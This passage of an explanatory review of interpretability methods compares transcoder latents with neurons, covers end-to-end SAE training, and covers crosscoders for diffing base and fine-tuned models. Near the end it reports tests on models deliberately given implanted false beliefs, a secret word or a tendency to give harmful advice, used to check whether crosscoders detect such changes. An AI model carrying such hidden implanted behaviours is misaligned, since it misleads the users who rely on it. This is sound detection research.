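Ordinary language models have no labelled features to compare transcoder latents with, so Shabalin and Piotrowski used neurons instead. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they looked for latents that closely match one neuron.

These models have gated neurons, whose strong activations are close to the product of two weighted sums of the input, $g$ and $u$. That product can be rewritten as

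$$gu = \tfrac14\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right].$$

A strong positive activation therefore requires a large $g+u$, and a strong negative one requires a large $g-u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the positive and negative cases as two units, whose input directions are the sum and the difference of the neuron's two weight vectors. Their output directions are the same except for opposite signs.

A latent counts as a match if its encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity with the same neuron, usually above 0.6 or 0.7. Such a match is very unlikely to be chance. In Gemma 3 4B, a random direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with the most similar of a layer's 20,480 units. In most of the transcoders, the matching latents also form a separate cluster, so the cut-off isn't entirely arbitrary, although the best cut-off varies between 0.6 and 0.9.

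The matches are a minority of latents but account for most of the activity in later layers. These figures are from two thirds of the way through each model:

| Model | Latents in dictionary | Share that match a neuron | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 164,000 | 8.0% | 56.1% |
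| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, almost none of the activity comes from matching latents. The share also depends on how the transcoder is trained, so it isn't a fixed property of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a TopK transcoder with about 256,000 latents on layer 22 of the same model. Matches made up 20% of its activations, compared with 63.8% for the public JumpReLU transcoder at that layer. A stricter cut-off might explain some of this difference.

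In Gemma 3 4B, the typical matching latent is active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. This may explain much of the latents' advantage in explanation scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily one unit's examples could be distinguished from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on the strongest examples, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activation strengths. A latent that keeps only a neuron's strong activations would therefore be easier to describe without representing anything new.

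Three further results suggest that the matching latents are the part of the transcoder most closely tied to the MLP. One compares Jacobians, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The similarity was about the same using the matching latents alone, but only about 0.05 using all the others together.

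A latent that reflects the network should appear each time the same transcoder is trained, even with different random starting values. In two training runs with 32,000 latents each, 9,800 latents appeared both times, and 7,600 of these matched a neuron.

Latents that didn't match a neuron also moved less during training. In a TopK transcoder, their encoder directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while matching latents kept almost none of their starting direction. This resembles the small movements that Korznikov and colleagues found early in SAE training. The pattern didn't hold in a JumpReLU transcoder, where most active latents turned a long way whether or not they matched a neuron.

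Latents that match neurons can also contribute to the model's computations. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 neurons in one layer are central to addition. Most of the transcoder latents that write to the same part of the output match these neurons, and removing the matching latents' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Can neurons replace the transcoder altogether?

If the most important latents are mostly neurons, a sparsified MLP might serve the same purpose as a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski's sparsified MLP for Gemma 3 4B, with a learned linear map, had lower KL divergence than transcoders but higher FVU. They found the same pattern in the other model families they tested.

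The linear map is essential, since without it the FVU in Gemma 3 4B rose above 1 and the KL divergence was high. Adding a skip connection from the MLP's input also lowered the FVU below the transcoders' level but hardly changed the KL divergence.

So neurons can beat transcoders on both scores, but with extra weights and training. The linear map for Gemma 3 4B was trained on KL divergence, has about 6.5 million weights and operates on every token. The skip connection adds about 6.5 million more. L0 includes neither matrix, and most of the transcoders in the comparison had no such matrices. A fair test would give a transcoder the same two matrices and training, then check whether learned latents still added anything.

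Neurons also do worse than some transcoders in attribution graphs, which trace influence through a model. At an L0 between 10 and 100, the public Gemma transcoders had higher replacement scores than the sparsified MLPs, but TopK transcoders didn't. So whether neurons can replace a transcoder depends on which transcoder and which score are used.

### Do transcoders discover features or select neurons?

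In later layers, much of what an active transcoder latent represents was already present in a single neuron. The transcoder selects that neuron and removes its weaker activations. The resulting latent is easier to interpret and still connected to the network's own computation, but it isn't a newly discovered feature that was spread across many neurons.

Some transcoder latents represent things that individual neurons don't, such as particular pairs of words. For 1,500 common word pairs, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the right pair 75.6% of the time, compared with almost never for the best neuron. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder combined small groups of neurons into latents specifically about red.

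These two examples support different conclusions. The latents for "red" recombine neurons that the model was using for the task. A latent for a word pair could instead reflect the training text, because giving a common pair its own latent lowers the error whether or not the MLP treats the pair as a unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

Their results from repeated training are more favourable to discovery than their title suggests. As dictionaries get larger, more latents appear in both runs without matching a neuron:

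| Latents in dictionary | In both runs | Of these, match a neuron | Of these, match no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

In the largest dictionary, more than half of the repeatable latents match no single neuron. These unmatched latents make up only about 1% of that dictionary and are active much less often than the matched ones, so they would barely affect an average score. The count of unmatched latents may be too low, because all of these transcoders trained on roughly 490 million tokens, which gives the rarest latents in the largest dictionary few examples to learn from.

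Repeatability is limited evidence that a latent is the network's own, because a pattern in the text can produce the same latent twice. The latents also depend on the encoder's starting values. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder at the neurons' own directions instead of random ones, the share of latents with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. A dictionary made almost entirely of neuron-like latents can therefore fit an MLP as well as one with few of them, and the error alone can't show which is closer to how the network works.

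Matching individual neurons isn't always the right goal either. *Sparse Transformer* also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller MLP drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, which often had unrelated meanings. A dictionary that selected those 1,024 neurons would match the network's units but miss the simpler features they mix. Training a transcoder on the smaller MLP would directly test whether its latents match that MLP's 1,024 neurons or the sparse MLP's 8,192.

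## What changes when a dictionary is trained on the model's output?

An end-to-end dictionary learns from the model's final predictions, so it can leave out parts of an activation that later layers don't use. In the middle of GPT2-small, training this way reduced the damage to the model's predictions by more than half at the same L0. It also made the activation's reconstruction much worse, and the later layers may compute the right prediction differently than they normally do.

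### Variance and effect on the output

Let $e = a - \hat a$ be a dictionary's error on one activation. Squared error is $e^\top e$, which counts an error of a given length equally in every direction. The effect on the model's predictions depends on the direction. For small errors, it is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, e^\top F\, e,$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) describes how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to changes in the activation.

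Suppose direction A has a variance of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.0002, while direction B has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.2. Replacing A with its average adds 100 to the squared error and 0.01 to the KL divergence, while replacing B with its average adds 1 and 0.1. A dictionary with room for only one of them should keep A if the goal is to minimise squared error, or B if the goal is to preserve the model's predictions.

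Real activations can be even more lopsided. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits FVU into a part for the direction of greatest variance, which holds a share $w_1$ of the total, and a part for everything else:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{top}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the rest holds only about 0.1% of the variance. SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the rest unexplained. Squared error can therefore be almost unaffected by reconstruction errors in most directions, though these figures don't show which part the model uses.

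### One training step under each loss

Braun and colleagues compared three losses on GPT2-small, which has 12 layers. For an SAE that reads the residual stream just before layer 6, a training step with the ordinary local loss needs only the activation $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat a$, so it does not involve the later layers.

An end-to-end training step runs the model twice on the same text, once unmodified, giving the probabilities $p$, and once with $\hat a$ in place of $a$, giving $\hat p$. It then backpropagates the KL divergence between $p$ and $\hat p$ through the frozen later layers to the SAE. Each latent's weights change according to how its contribution affects the prediction, so training does not correct errors in $\hat a$ that have no effect on the prediction.

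The third loss uses the same two runs but also compares their activations at every later layer:

$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p, p) + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the downstream term. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so this loss doesn't directly penalise errors in $\hat a$ either.

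### Results on GPT2-small

Each SAE had 46,080 latents and trained on about 410 million tokens. These are the increases in the model's loss, in nats, for dictionaries with similar L0 (in brackets):

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end with downstream term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

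Braun and colleagues compared the SAEs at the same L0, interpolating for values between 50 and 300. At layer 6, both end-to-end versions increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. The advantage was smaller at layer 10. Giving the local SAEs 76,800 latents or twice as much text didn't noticeably help.

End-to-end dictionaries also used fewer latents to reach a given loss. With similar loss increases at layer 6, the local SAE had an L0 of 69 and used about 26,000 different latents over 500,000 tokens. The end-to-end SAE had an L0 of 28 and used 22,000, and the version with the downstream term had an L0 of 37 and used 15,000. L0 is the more reliable comparison, because a higher learning rate reduced the total number of latents used under all three training losses with little drop in performance.

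Training on KL divergence gives a lower loss increase, as expected, since the two measures are closely related. Braun and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. That is reasonable, but when a dictionary is trained this way, the loss increase isn't independent evidence that its latents are the network's own features.

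Explanation scores are more independent. GPT-4 Turbo described about 200 latents per dictionary from their strongest examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the descriptions to predict activations on other strong examples. The table gives the downstream version's average score minus the local SAE's, with the p-value for the difference:

| Layer | At similar L0 | At similar loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (p = 0.61) | 0.08 (p = 0.0057) |
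| 6 | −0.01 (p = 0.71) | 0.10 (p = 0.00044) |
| 10 | 0.03 (p = 0.33) | 0.02 (p = 0.41) |

The two significant differences would remain significant after correcting for six comparisons. But at a similar loss increase, the downstream version had only about half as many active latents, and sparser dictionaries are often easier to interpret. At similar L0 there was no detectable difference, although the confidence intervals were wide enough to allow a gap of about 0.05 in either direction. The gain therefore seems to come from using fewer active latents, which is still useful to someone who has to read them.

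### 593 latents against 2

To see what the extra latents in the local SAEs represented, Braun and colleagues mapped the latents, placing those with similar decoder directions close together. One region of the layer 10 map contained 593 latents from the local SAE and only 2 from the version with the downstream term. Some of the 593 were interpretable. They had no obvious topic in common, but they all pointed away from the direction of greatest variance in the activations.

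That direction is almost exactly the direction of the huge activations at the first token of a text. For the downstream version, the correlation between the original and reconstructed values along this direction was 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 at all other positions, where the local SAE did much better.

This large error was nearly harmless. At every position after the first, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along this direction with its value from another text. This changed the model's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, the lowest among the 30 directions with the greatest variance. Outside the first position, then, the local SAE was accurately reconstructing a component that had little effect on the output.

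The 593 latents weren't necessarily useless, because each pointed only partly away from this direction and could also represent something else. They made up less than 2% of the latents the local SAE used, so they can't account for its whole disadvantage.

Other regions showed more ordinary differences. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate latents for "led by", "posted by" and "killed by", while the downstream version's latents responded to "by" in a wide range of contexts. But the downstream version didn't always make fewer distinctions. One region, mostly for the marker between documents, contained 48 downstream latents and only 2 local ones.

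### Worse reconstruction and a different route

End-to-end SAEs reconstruct activations badly partly because their reconstructions are too short. At layer 10, excluding the first position, the average reconstruction had 91% of the original vector's length for the local SAE, 32% for the downstream version and 15% for the purely end-to-end one. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a short vector that points in the right direction can still lead to the right prediction. However, later layers add outputs of roughly normal size to the shortened vector, so the earlier information makes up a smaller share of the total than it should. Correcting for length improved the end-to-end scores a lot but left them below the local SAE's, because the directions were also less accurate.

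A wrong direction can be misleading as well as imprecise. Suppose the model normally represents "France" and "capital" at layer 6, and layer 8 combines them to predict "Paris". An end-to-end latent could write "Paris" into the residual stream at layer 6. The prediction would be right, but a researcher who studied the latent would wrongly conclude that the model computes the answer by layer 6.

The downstream term would penalise this shortcut, because the activations at layers 7 and 8 would contain "Paris" too early and might lack "France". In the experiments, purely end-to-end SAEs had much larger errors than local SAEs at every later layer. SAEs trained with the downstream term had almost the same errors as local SAEs in the last layers. Their latents were also similar across random seeds, like those of local SAEs, while purely end-to-end training found quite different latents each time.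 Many sets of latents can apparently produce the same predictions, and matching the intermediate activations rules out many of them.

The downstream term brings back part of the original problem, though. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so most of the error at layer 6 is still there at layer 7. Penalizing squared error at layer 7 therefore partly rewards accurate reconstruction at layer 6, even of directions with high variance and little effect on the output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage less important features. They also had to choose its weight by hand, and used 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10.

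Both end-to-end versions took about 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as ordinary SAEs. The difference can be larger in practice, because ordinary training can store activations once, shuffle them and reuse them for many SAEs. End-to-end training needs whole texts in order and has to run the model at every step.

### A short finetune gives most of the benefit

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, avoids most of this cost by training an SAE on squared error and adding KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss in this final stage is

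$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12\left(\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{\mathrm{KL}},$$

with any sparsity penalty added as before. If a batch has a squared error of 200 and a KL divergence of 0.4, then $\alpha$ is 500, both terms equal 200, and so does their average. The total keeps its old scale, so the sparsity penalty needs little or no retuning. Training must treat $\alpha$ as a constant within each batch, because otherwise the KL term would just be another copy of the squared error.

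The finetune closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active, in about half the time. With only 20 active latents, it did worse and hadn't converged. The end-to-end baseline included squared error at the SAE's own layer, unlike either GPT-2 version, so the result doesn't show how those versions would compare with the finetune. Finetuning with KL divergence alone, without squared error, gave nearly the same validation loss but much worse reconstruction.

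Much of the loss increase from an ordinary SAE seems to have a simple cause. Karvonen got more than half of the finetune's benefit from a rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weight matrices, which is too small a change to replace thousands of latents with new ones. Separate corrections after the SAE also helped, but added little once the SAE had been finetuned. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed activations along the directions of individual latents and found that end-to-end latents didn't affect the output more strongly than ordinary ones. A smaller loss increase is therefore weak evidence that each latent matters more to the model.

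Karvonen finetuned existing SAEs for 15 million tokens and got mixed results on SAEBench. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and causal editing but did worse on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off latents makes a classifier less biased. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on spurious correlation removal and getting worse on causal editing. ReLU SAEs may have had more to gain because the L1 penalty shrinks their latent activations. The small changes in TopK SAEs are hard to interpret because few SAEBench measures could reliably separate similar dictionaries in Chanin's tests.

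Full end-to-end training did clearly worse than ordinary training on several measures, including causal editing and absorption, even though its cross-entropy was similar to the finetuned SAE's. Karvonen suspects the cause is unshuffled text, since neighbouring tokens make each batch repetitive. But raising the batch size from 2 texts to 32 during finetuning made no significant difference, which is slight evidence against this explanation. End-to-end latents may also be closer to what the model uses but harder to match with human-labelled concepts.

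### Transcoders trained on the output

With transcoders, the risk of a different route increases because several of them can replace MLPs at once and learn to correct each other's errors. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this on a small language model with four layers and a loss of 2.71 nats. They trained per-layer transcoders for all four MLPs together on KL divergence, in two ways. In one, each encoder read the residual stream of the original model. In the other, it read a stream that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Then they swapped the inputs:

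| Inputs during training | Lowest loss increase with the same inputs | Loss increase with the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| With earlier errors | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

An increase of 3 nats means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 20. Cross-layer transcoders failed in the same way. If each transcoder had closely imitated its MLP, changing the inputs should have mattered much less. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another.

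Unfamiliar inputs could also explain some of the failure, but another test makes it less likely that they explain all of it. Transcoders trained one at a time on KL divergence had also received only original activations as input, yet when all four replaced the MLPs together, the loss rose by only 0.56 to 0.99. Joint training, rather than unfamiliar inputs alone, seems to have caused most of the failure.

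Output-based training also made the transcoders less consistent across seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each kind of transcoder with two seeds and matched every latent to the most similar one in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on squared error and 0.44 for those trained on KL divergence. For cross-layer transcoders, the figures were 0.61 and 0.35. The transcoders trained on KL divergence also scored worse on a test in which a language model had to pick out which of five passages didn't activate a latent. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much consistency across seeds matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

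Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) found a way to limit this compensation in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They kept the MLPs of a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trained a transcoder at each of its 28 layers to add what a reasoning-trained version of the model does differently. Their loss combines KL divergence, squared error in the residual stream and a "bridging" term. For the bridging term, they pick a random layer at each step, run either the adapted model or the reasoning model up to that layer, and continue with the other. They do this in both orders and penalize predictions that differ from the reasoning model's. A transcoder that relied on later ones to fix its errors would fail when it was followed by the reasoning model's layers instead.

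Replacing only some of the layers always changed the predictions less than replacing all of them, the opposite of what one would expect if the transcoders depended on each other. With the adapters, the most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 9% to 14% of tokens, compared with 28.5% when the base model's MLPs had no adapters.

Hu and colleagues also trained a version without the bridging term. Its squared error in the residual stream stayed very low, but partial replacements did more damage, especially when transcoders replaced the last layers. Matching later activations by squared error, as the downstream term for SAEs does, may not be enough to make a set of transcoders interchangeable with the original layers. The bridging term hasn't yet been tested on transcoders that replace whole MLPs, which is harder. The adapters only had to model a difference, with at most about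 10 active latents per layer, while the base model's MLPs computed the rest.

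## How should crosscoders be judged, across layers and across models?

Crosscoders need different scores for their two uses. A crosscoder trained on several layers of one model should describe their activity more compactly than separate SAEs can, and reconstruction error helps measure this. One trained on two models should correctly identify which latents belong to only one of them, which reconstruction error does little to measure.

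### What a latent can read

Lindsey and colleagues use the term "acausal" for the basic crosscoder, whose latents read every layer. Besides the weakly causal variant, they describe a strictly causal one. Each of its latents reads one layer and reconstructs only what the network computes from that point on, as in a cross-layer transcoder.

An acausal crosscoder can use late layers to reconstruct early ones, so some of its advantage over per-layer SAEs may come from this extra information. Strictly causal crosscoders avoid this problem but can't capture what attention does, because each latent reads only one token position and attention brings in information from others.

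### Eighteen layers, and three ways to match

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one for each layer. Both used the same L1 coefficient, and the team rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers contributed about equally to the loss. The better method depended on what they held equal:

| Held equal | Measured | Better method |
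|---|---|---|
| Total number of latents | loss | crosscoder, by a wide margin |
| Training compute | loss | SAEs, which needed about half the compute for the same loss at large budgets |
| Latents active across the whole model | squared error | crosscoder, by a wide margin |

The reversal between the top two rows comes from the size of a crosscoder latent, which has an encoder and a decoder vector for each of the 18 layers. Suppose a crosscoder with 18,000 latents is compared with 18 SAEs, one per layer. If the total number of latents is matched, each SAE has 1,000, and a training step takes 18 times as much compute for the crosscoder as for the SAEs together. If compute is matched instead, each SAE has 18,000 latents, or 324,000 in total, 18 times as many as the crosscoder.

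The loss here includes the sparsity penalty, which counts a latent once for every layer it writes to, so the loss measures how sparsely the dictionary describes each layer. Someone who has to read the latents cares more about their total number. The crosscoder does so well when L0 is counted across the whole model because it doesn't need a new latent at each layer for a feature that persists across layers.

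That count slightly favors the crosscoder. A latent's direction often changes a lot between layers, even where its decoder vectors stay long, so one latent may stand for several different directions. A fairer count would also group SAE latents that are active on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues say this might work in theory but expect it to be difficult, because SAE training is partly random and separate SAEs may split the same features differently.

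Restricting the latents didn't produce a clearly better trade-off. When each latent covered only a window of neighbouring layers, the loss moved steadily from the SAEs' level to the full crosscoder's as the window grew, and no width stood out. The weakly causal version used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal one and slightly less efficiently than the SAEs, but it needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal one for the same performance. Faster code for sparse decoders might make it more compute-efficient than the SAEs.

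None of this measures whether the latents are understandable. Lindsey and colleagues found crosscoder latents about as interpretable as SAE latents, but only anecdotally.

### Do the latents act separately?

A short list of latents is less useful if their effects depend on one another. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this dependence using compact proofs, where an explanation is better the more it shortens a proof of the model's performance. Running a model on every input proves its loss exactly, but takes the most computation. If each latent affected an MLP separately, one could calculate the effects one at a time and add them up.

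ReLU neurons prevent this. If one latent contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, the neuron's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2)=1$. Treated separately, the two latents would give $\mathrm{ReLU}(3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-2)=3$. In general, latent $j$ contributes

$$c_{jk} = z_j\,(w_k\cdot d_j)$$

to neuron $k$, where $w_k$ holds the neuron's input weights and $d_j$ is the latent's decoder vector at the layer the MLP reads. The latent with the largest contribution, ignoring signs, is the dominant one for that neuron and token. The study counts everything the other latents contribute as interaction, weighted by the length of the neuron's output vector. In the example, the dominant latent's share is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

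The main experiments used an acausal BatchTopK crosscoder with 1,536 latents, trained on activations from 17 points in a small model that writes children's stories. The dominant latent's average share was only 30%. A penalty on the other latents' contributions raised it to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss.

The study then kept only the dominant latent at each neuron and token in the middle MLP. The crosscoder with a moderate penalty retained 63% of the loss recovered by its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. A penalty five times as strong halved the fidelity of the full reconstruction.

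Two crosscoders can therefore have nearly the same reconstruction loss while one makes a computation much easier to follow. The trade-off between reconstruction and interaction looked similar in the Pythia models. However, the dominant latent can differ from neuron to neuron, so the 63% doesn't mean that one latent explains a token. The errors are also still too large for the proofs to guarantee anything useful about a whole model.

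Squared error against whole-model L0 is a reasonable measure of economy for crosscoders across layers, as long as the comparison also states the training compute. Anyone who wants to trace circuits should use a causal variant and also report the interactions.

### Reading the decoder lengths

With two models, the main question is which latents are new, and the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors give a first answer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, turn the two lengths into a score between 0 and 1:

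$$\Delta = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

They call a latent chat-only if its score is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Four made-up latents show how this works:

| Length in base model | Length in chat model | Score | Label |
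|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | shared |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | chat-only |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | none |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | base-only |

A chat-only latent may still have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using 1 million latents, the lengths fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model. Most of the model-specific latents were hard to interpret, so the groups may not reveal much about fine-tuning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also found that such latents tend to activate often and mix unrelated meanings.

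### How an L1 penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues show two ways the L1 penalty can produce latents that look specific to one model when both models represent the concept.

One is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the sparsity penalty has a weight of 0.5. If the latent reconstructs a true strength $s$ as $c$, the loss is $(s-c)^2 + 0.5c$, which is lowest at $c = s - 0.25$, or at zero when $s$ is below 0.25. The chat contribution shrinks slightly, to 1.75, but the base contribution drops to zero, so the latent looks chat-only.

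The other is decoupling, where two latents represent a concept that one shared latent could represent. Suppose the concept is equally strong in both models. A shared latent with activation 3 and two decoder vectors of length 1 adds $3\times(1+1)=6$ to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activation 3 and one decoder vector of length 1, add $3+3=6$. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent over the misleading pair.

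BatchTopK removes most of the incentive for both errors. It doesn't penalise decoder length, so nothing pushes a small but useful vector to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, and the misleading pair counts as two towards that limit, while a shared latent counts as one.

To check the labels without relying on decoder lengths, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For each latent, it finds the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

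$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta\, z_i\, d^{\text{chat}} - a_i^{\text{base}}\rVert^2.$$

It does the same for the chat model and takes the ratio $\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models whenever it occurs. If it is present in the chat model every time the latent is active, but in the base model 70% of those times, the ratio is 0.7.

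The team trained L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on several pairs of models, with each pair of crosscoders at a similar L0. The table shows how many of the latents labelled as specific to the fine-tuned model had a ratio above 0.6, and so were false:

| Fine-tuned model | False labels with L1 | False labels with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 | 1 of 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 | 13 of 97 |
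| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 | 2 of 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 235 of 246 | 0 of 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 | 0 of 0 |

On Gemma's chat model, the L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance in held-out text and the BatchTopK crosscoder about 88%. This gap gave no indication that two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only labels were wrong, while nearly all of the BatchTopK crosscoder's were right.

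BatchTopK does less well at finding everything that changed. In the medical and reasoning comparisons, it flagged no latents, so it had no false positives. Even on Gemma's chat model, 979 of its latents had ratios below 0.4, but decoder length identified only 134. Decoder length seems to be a conservative test for a BatchTopK crosscoder, with few false positives and many possible misses.

### Checking the labels by intervention

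Latent scaling only measures fit, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labelled latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activation in the middle layer, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. If those latents represent what chat training added, the KL divergence between this output and the chat model's own should fall.

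Adding every latent reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10. The results were almost identical for the two crosscoders, so they were about equally good by this measure of overall quality.

The two crosscoders differed in whether decoder lengths identified the latents that mattered. The team took the 3,176 latents with the highest decoder-length scores in each crosscoder and split them into top and bottom halves. Near the start of the response, the top half of the BatchTopK latents reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. The top half of the L1 latents did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead nearly closed the gap with BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents that its decoder lengths didn't identify.

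Explanation scores revealed part of the problem. The L1 latents with the worst shrinkage and decoupling had noticeably lower detection scores, while BatchTopK latents scored about the same across the range. The test was harder than usual because the inactive passages resembled the active ones. But a well-described latent can still have the wrong label, because a description such as "active on requests for summaries" doesn't identify which of the models represents such requests.

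Over whole responses, the part of the chat activation that even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it reconstructed. Just copying the chat model's activations at the special tokens that separate user and model turns also worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. A dictionary should beat a baseline like that before anyone credits it with locating chat behaviour, although the latents, unlike the baseline, identify concepts.

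### Finding small changes

The empty results for medical and reasoning training may reflect a bias in BatchTopK towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, while a latent for something new lowers it by 1.0 in one model, so BatchTopK selects the shared latent. Choosing latents separately for each model removed this bias but brought back decoupling, and it didn't increase the number of genuine chat-specific latents.

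*Delta-Crosscoder* instead trains on the difference between the models. It reserves 20% of its latents for shared features and adds a loss term that only the other 80%, $z_{\text{rest}}$, can reduce:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \big\lVert (a^{\text{tuned}} - a^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{dec}} - W^{\text{base}}_{\text{dec}})\,z_{\text{rest}}\big\rVert^2.$$

Some of the training text pairs ordinary prompts with answers from either the base model or the fine-tuned one. Both models process all of these answers, so the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the data.

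The study used ten models with known, narrow changes, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word, or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, it checked whether any of the three latents with the most one-sided decoder lengths controlled the changed behaviour and was active on relevant text. One latent, for example, made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it normally denies.

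By this standard, *Delta-Crosscoder* succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder that only reserved shared latents succeeded on six. BatchTopK succeeded on four with an L0 of 400, and on four or five with an L0 of 200 (the paper's count and its list disagree). The failures are misses, although the paper calls them "false positives".

Variance explained would have given the wrong ranking. For both models with implanted false beliefs, BatchTopK with an L0 of 400 explained 77.7% of the variance and found no working latent. *Delta-Crosscoder* explained about 72% and found one in each. BatchTopK's higher L0 accounts for at least some of its better reconstruction, but it didn't help find the change.

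A method designed to find differences between models might also report differences that don't exist. To check for this, the study compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. It divided each latent's decoder length in one copy by the sum of its lengths in both, so 0.5 means perfectly shared. Every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but identical copies are the easiest possible case, and two models that differ only in irrelevant ways would be a harder test. Dictionaries may not be necessary for finding differences, since a method that examines activation differences directly, with an AI agent asking follow-up questions, did about as well overall and better on one kind of change.

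### Comparing different architectures

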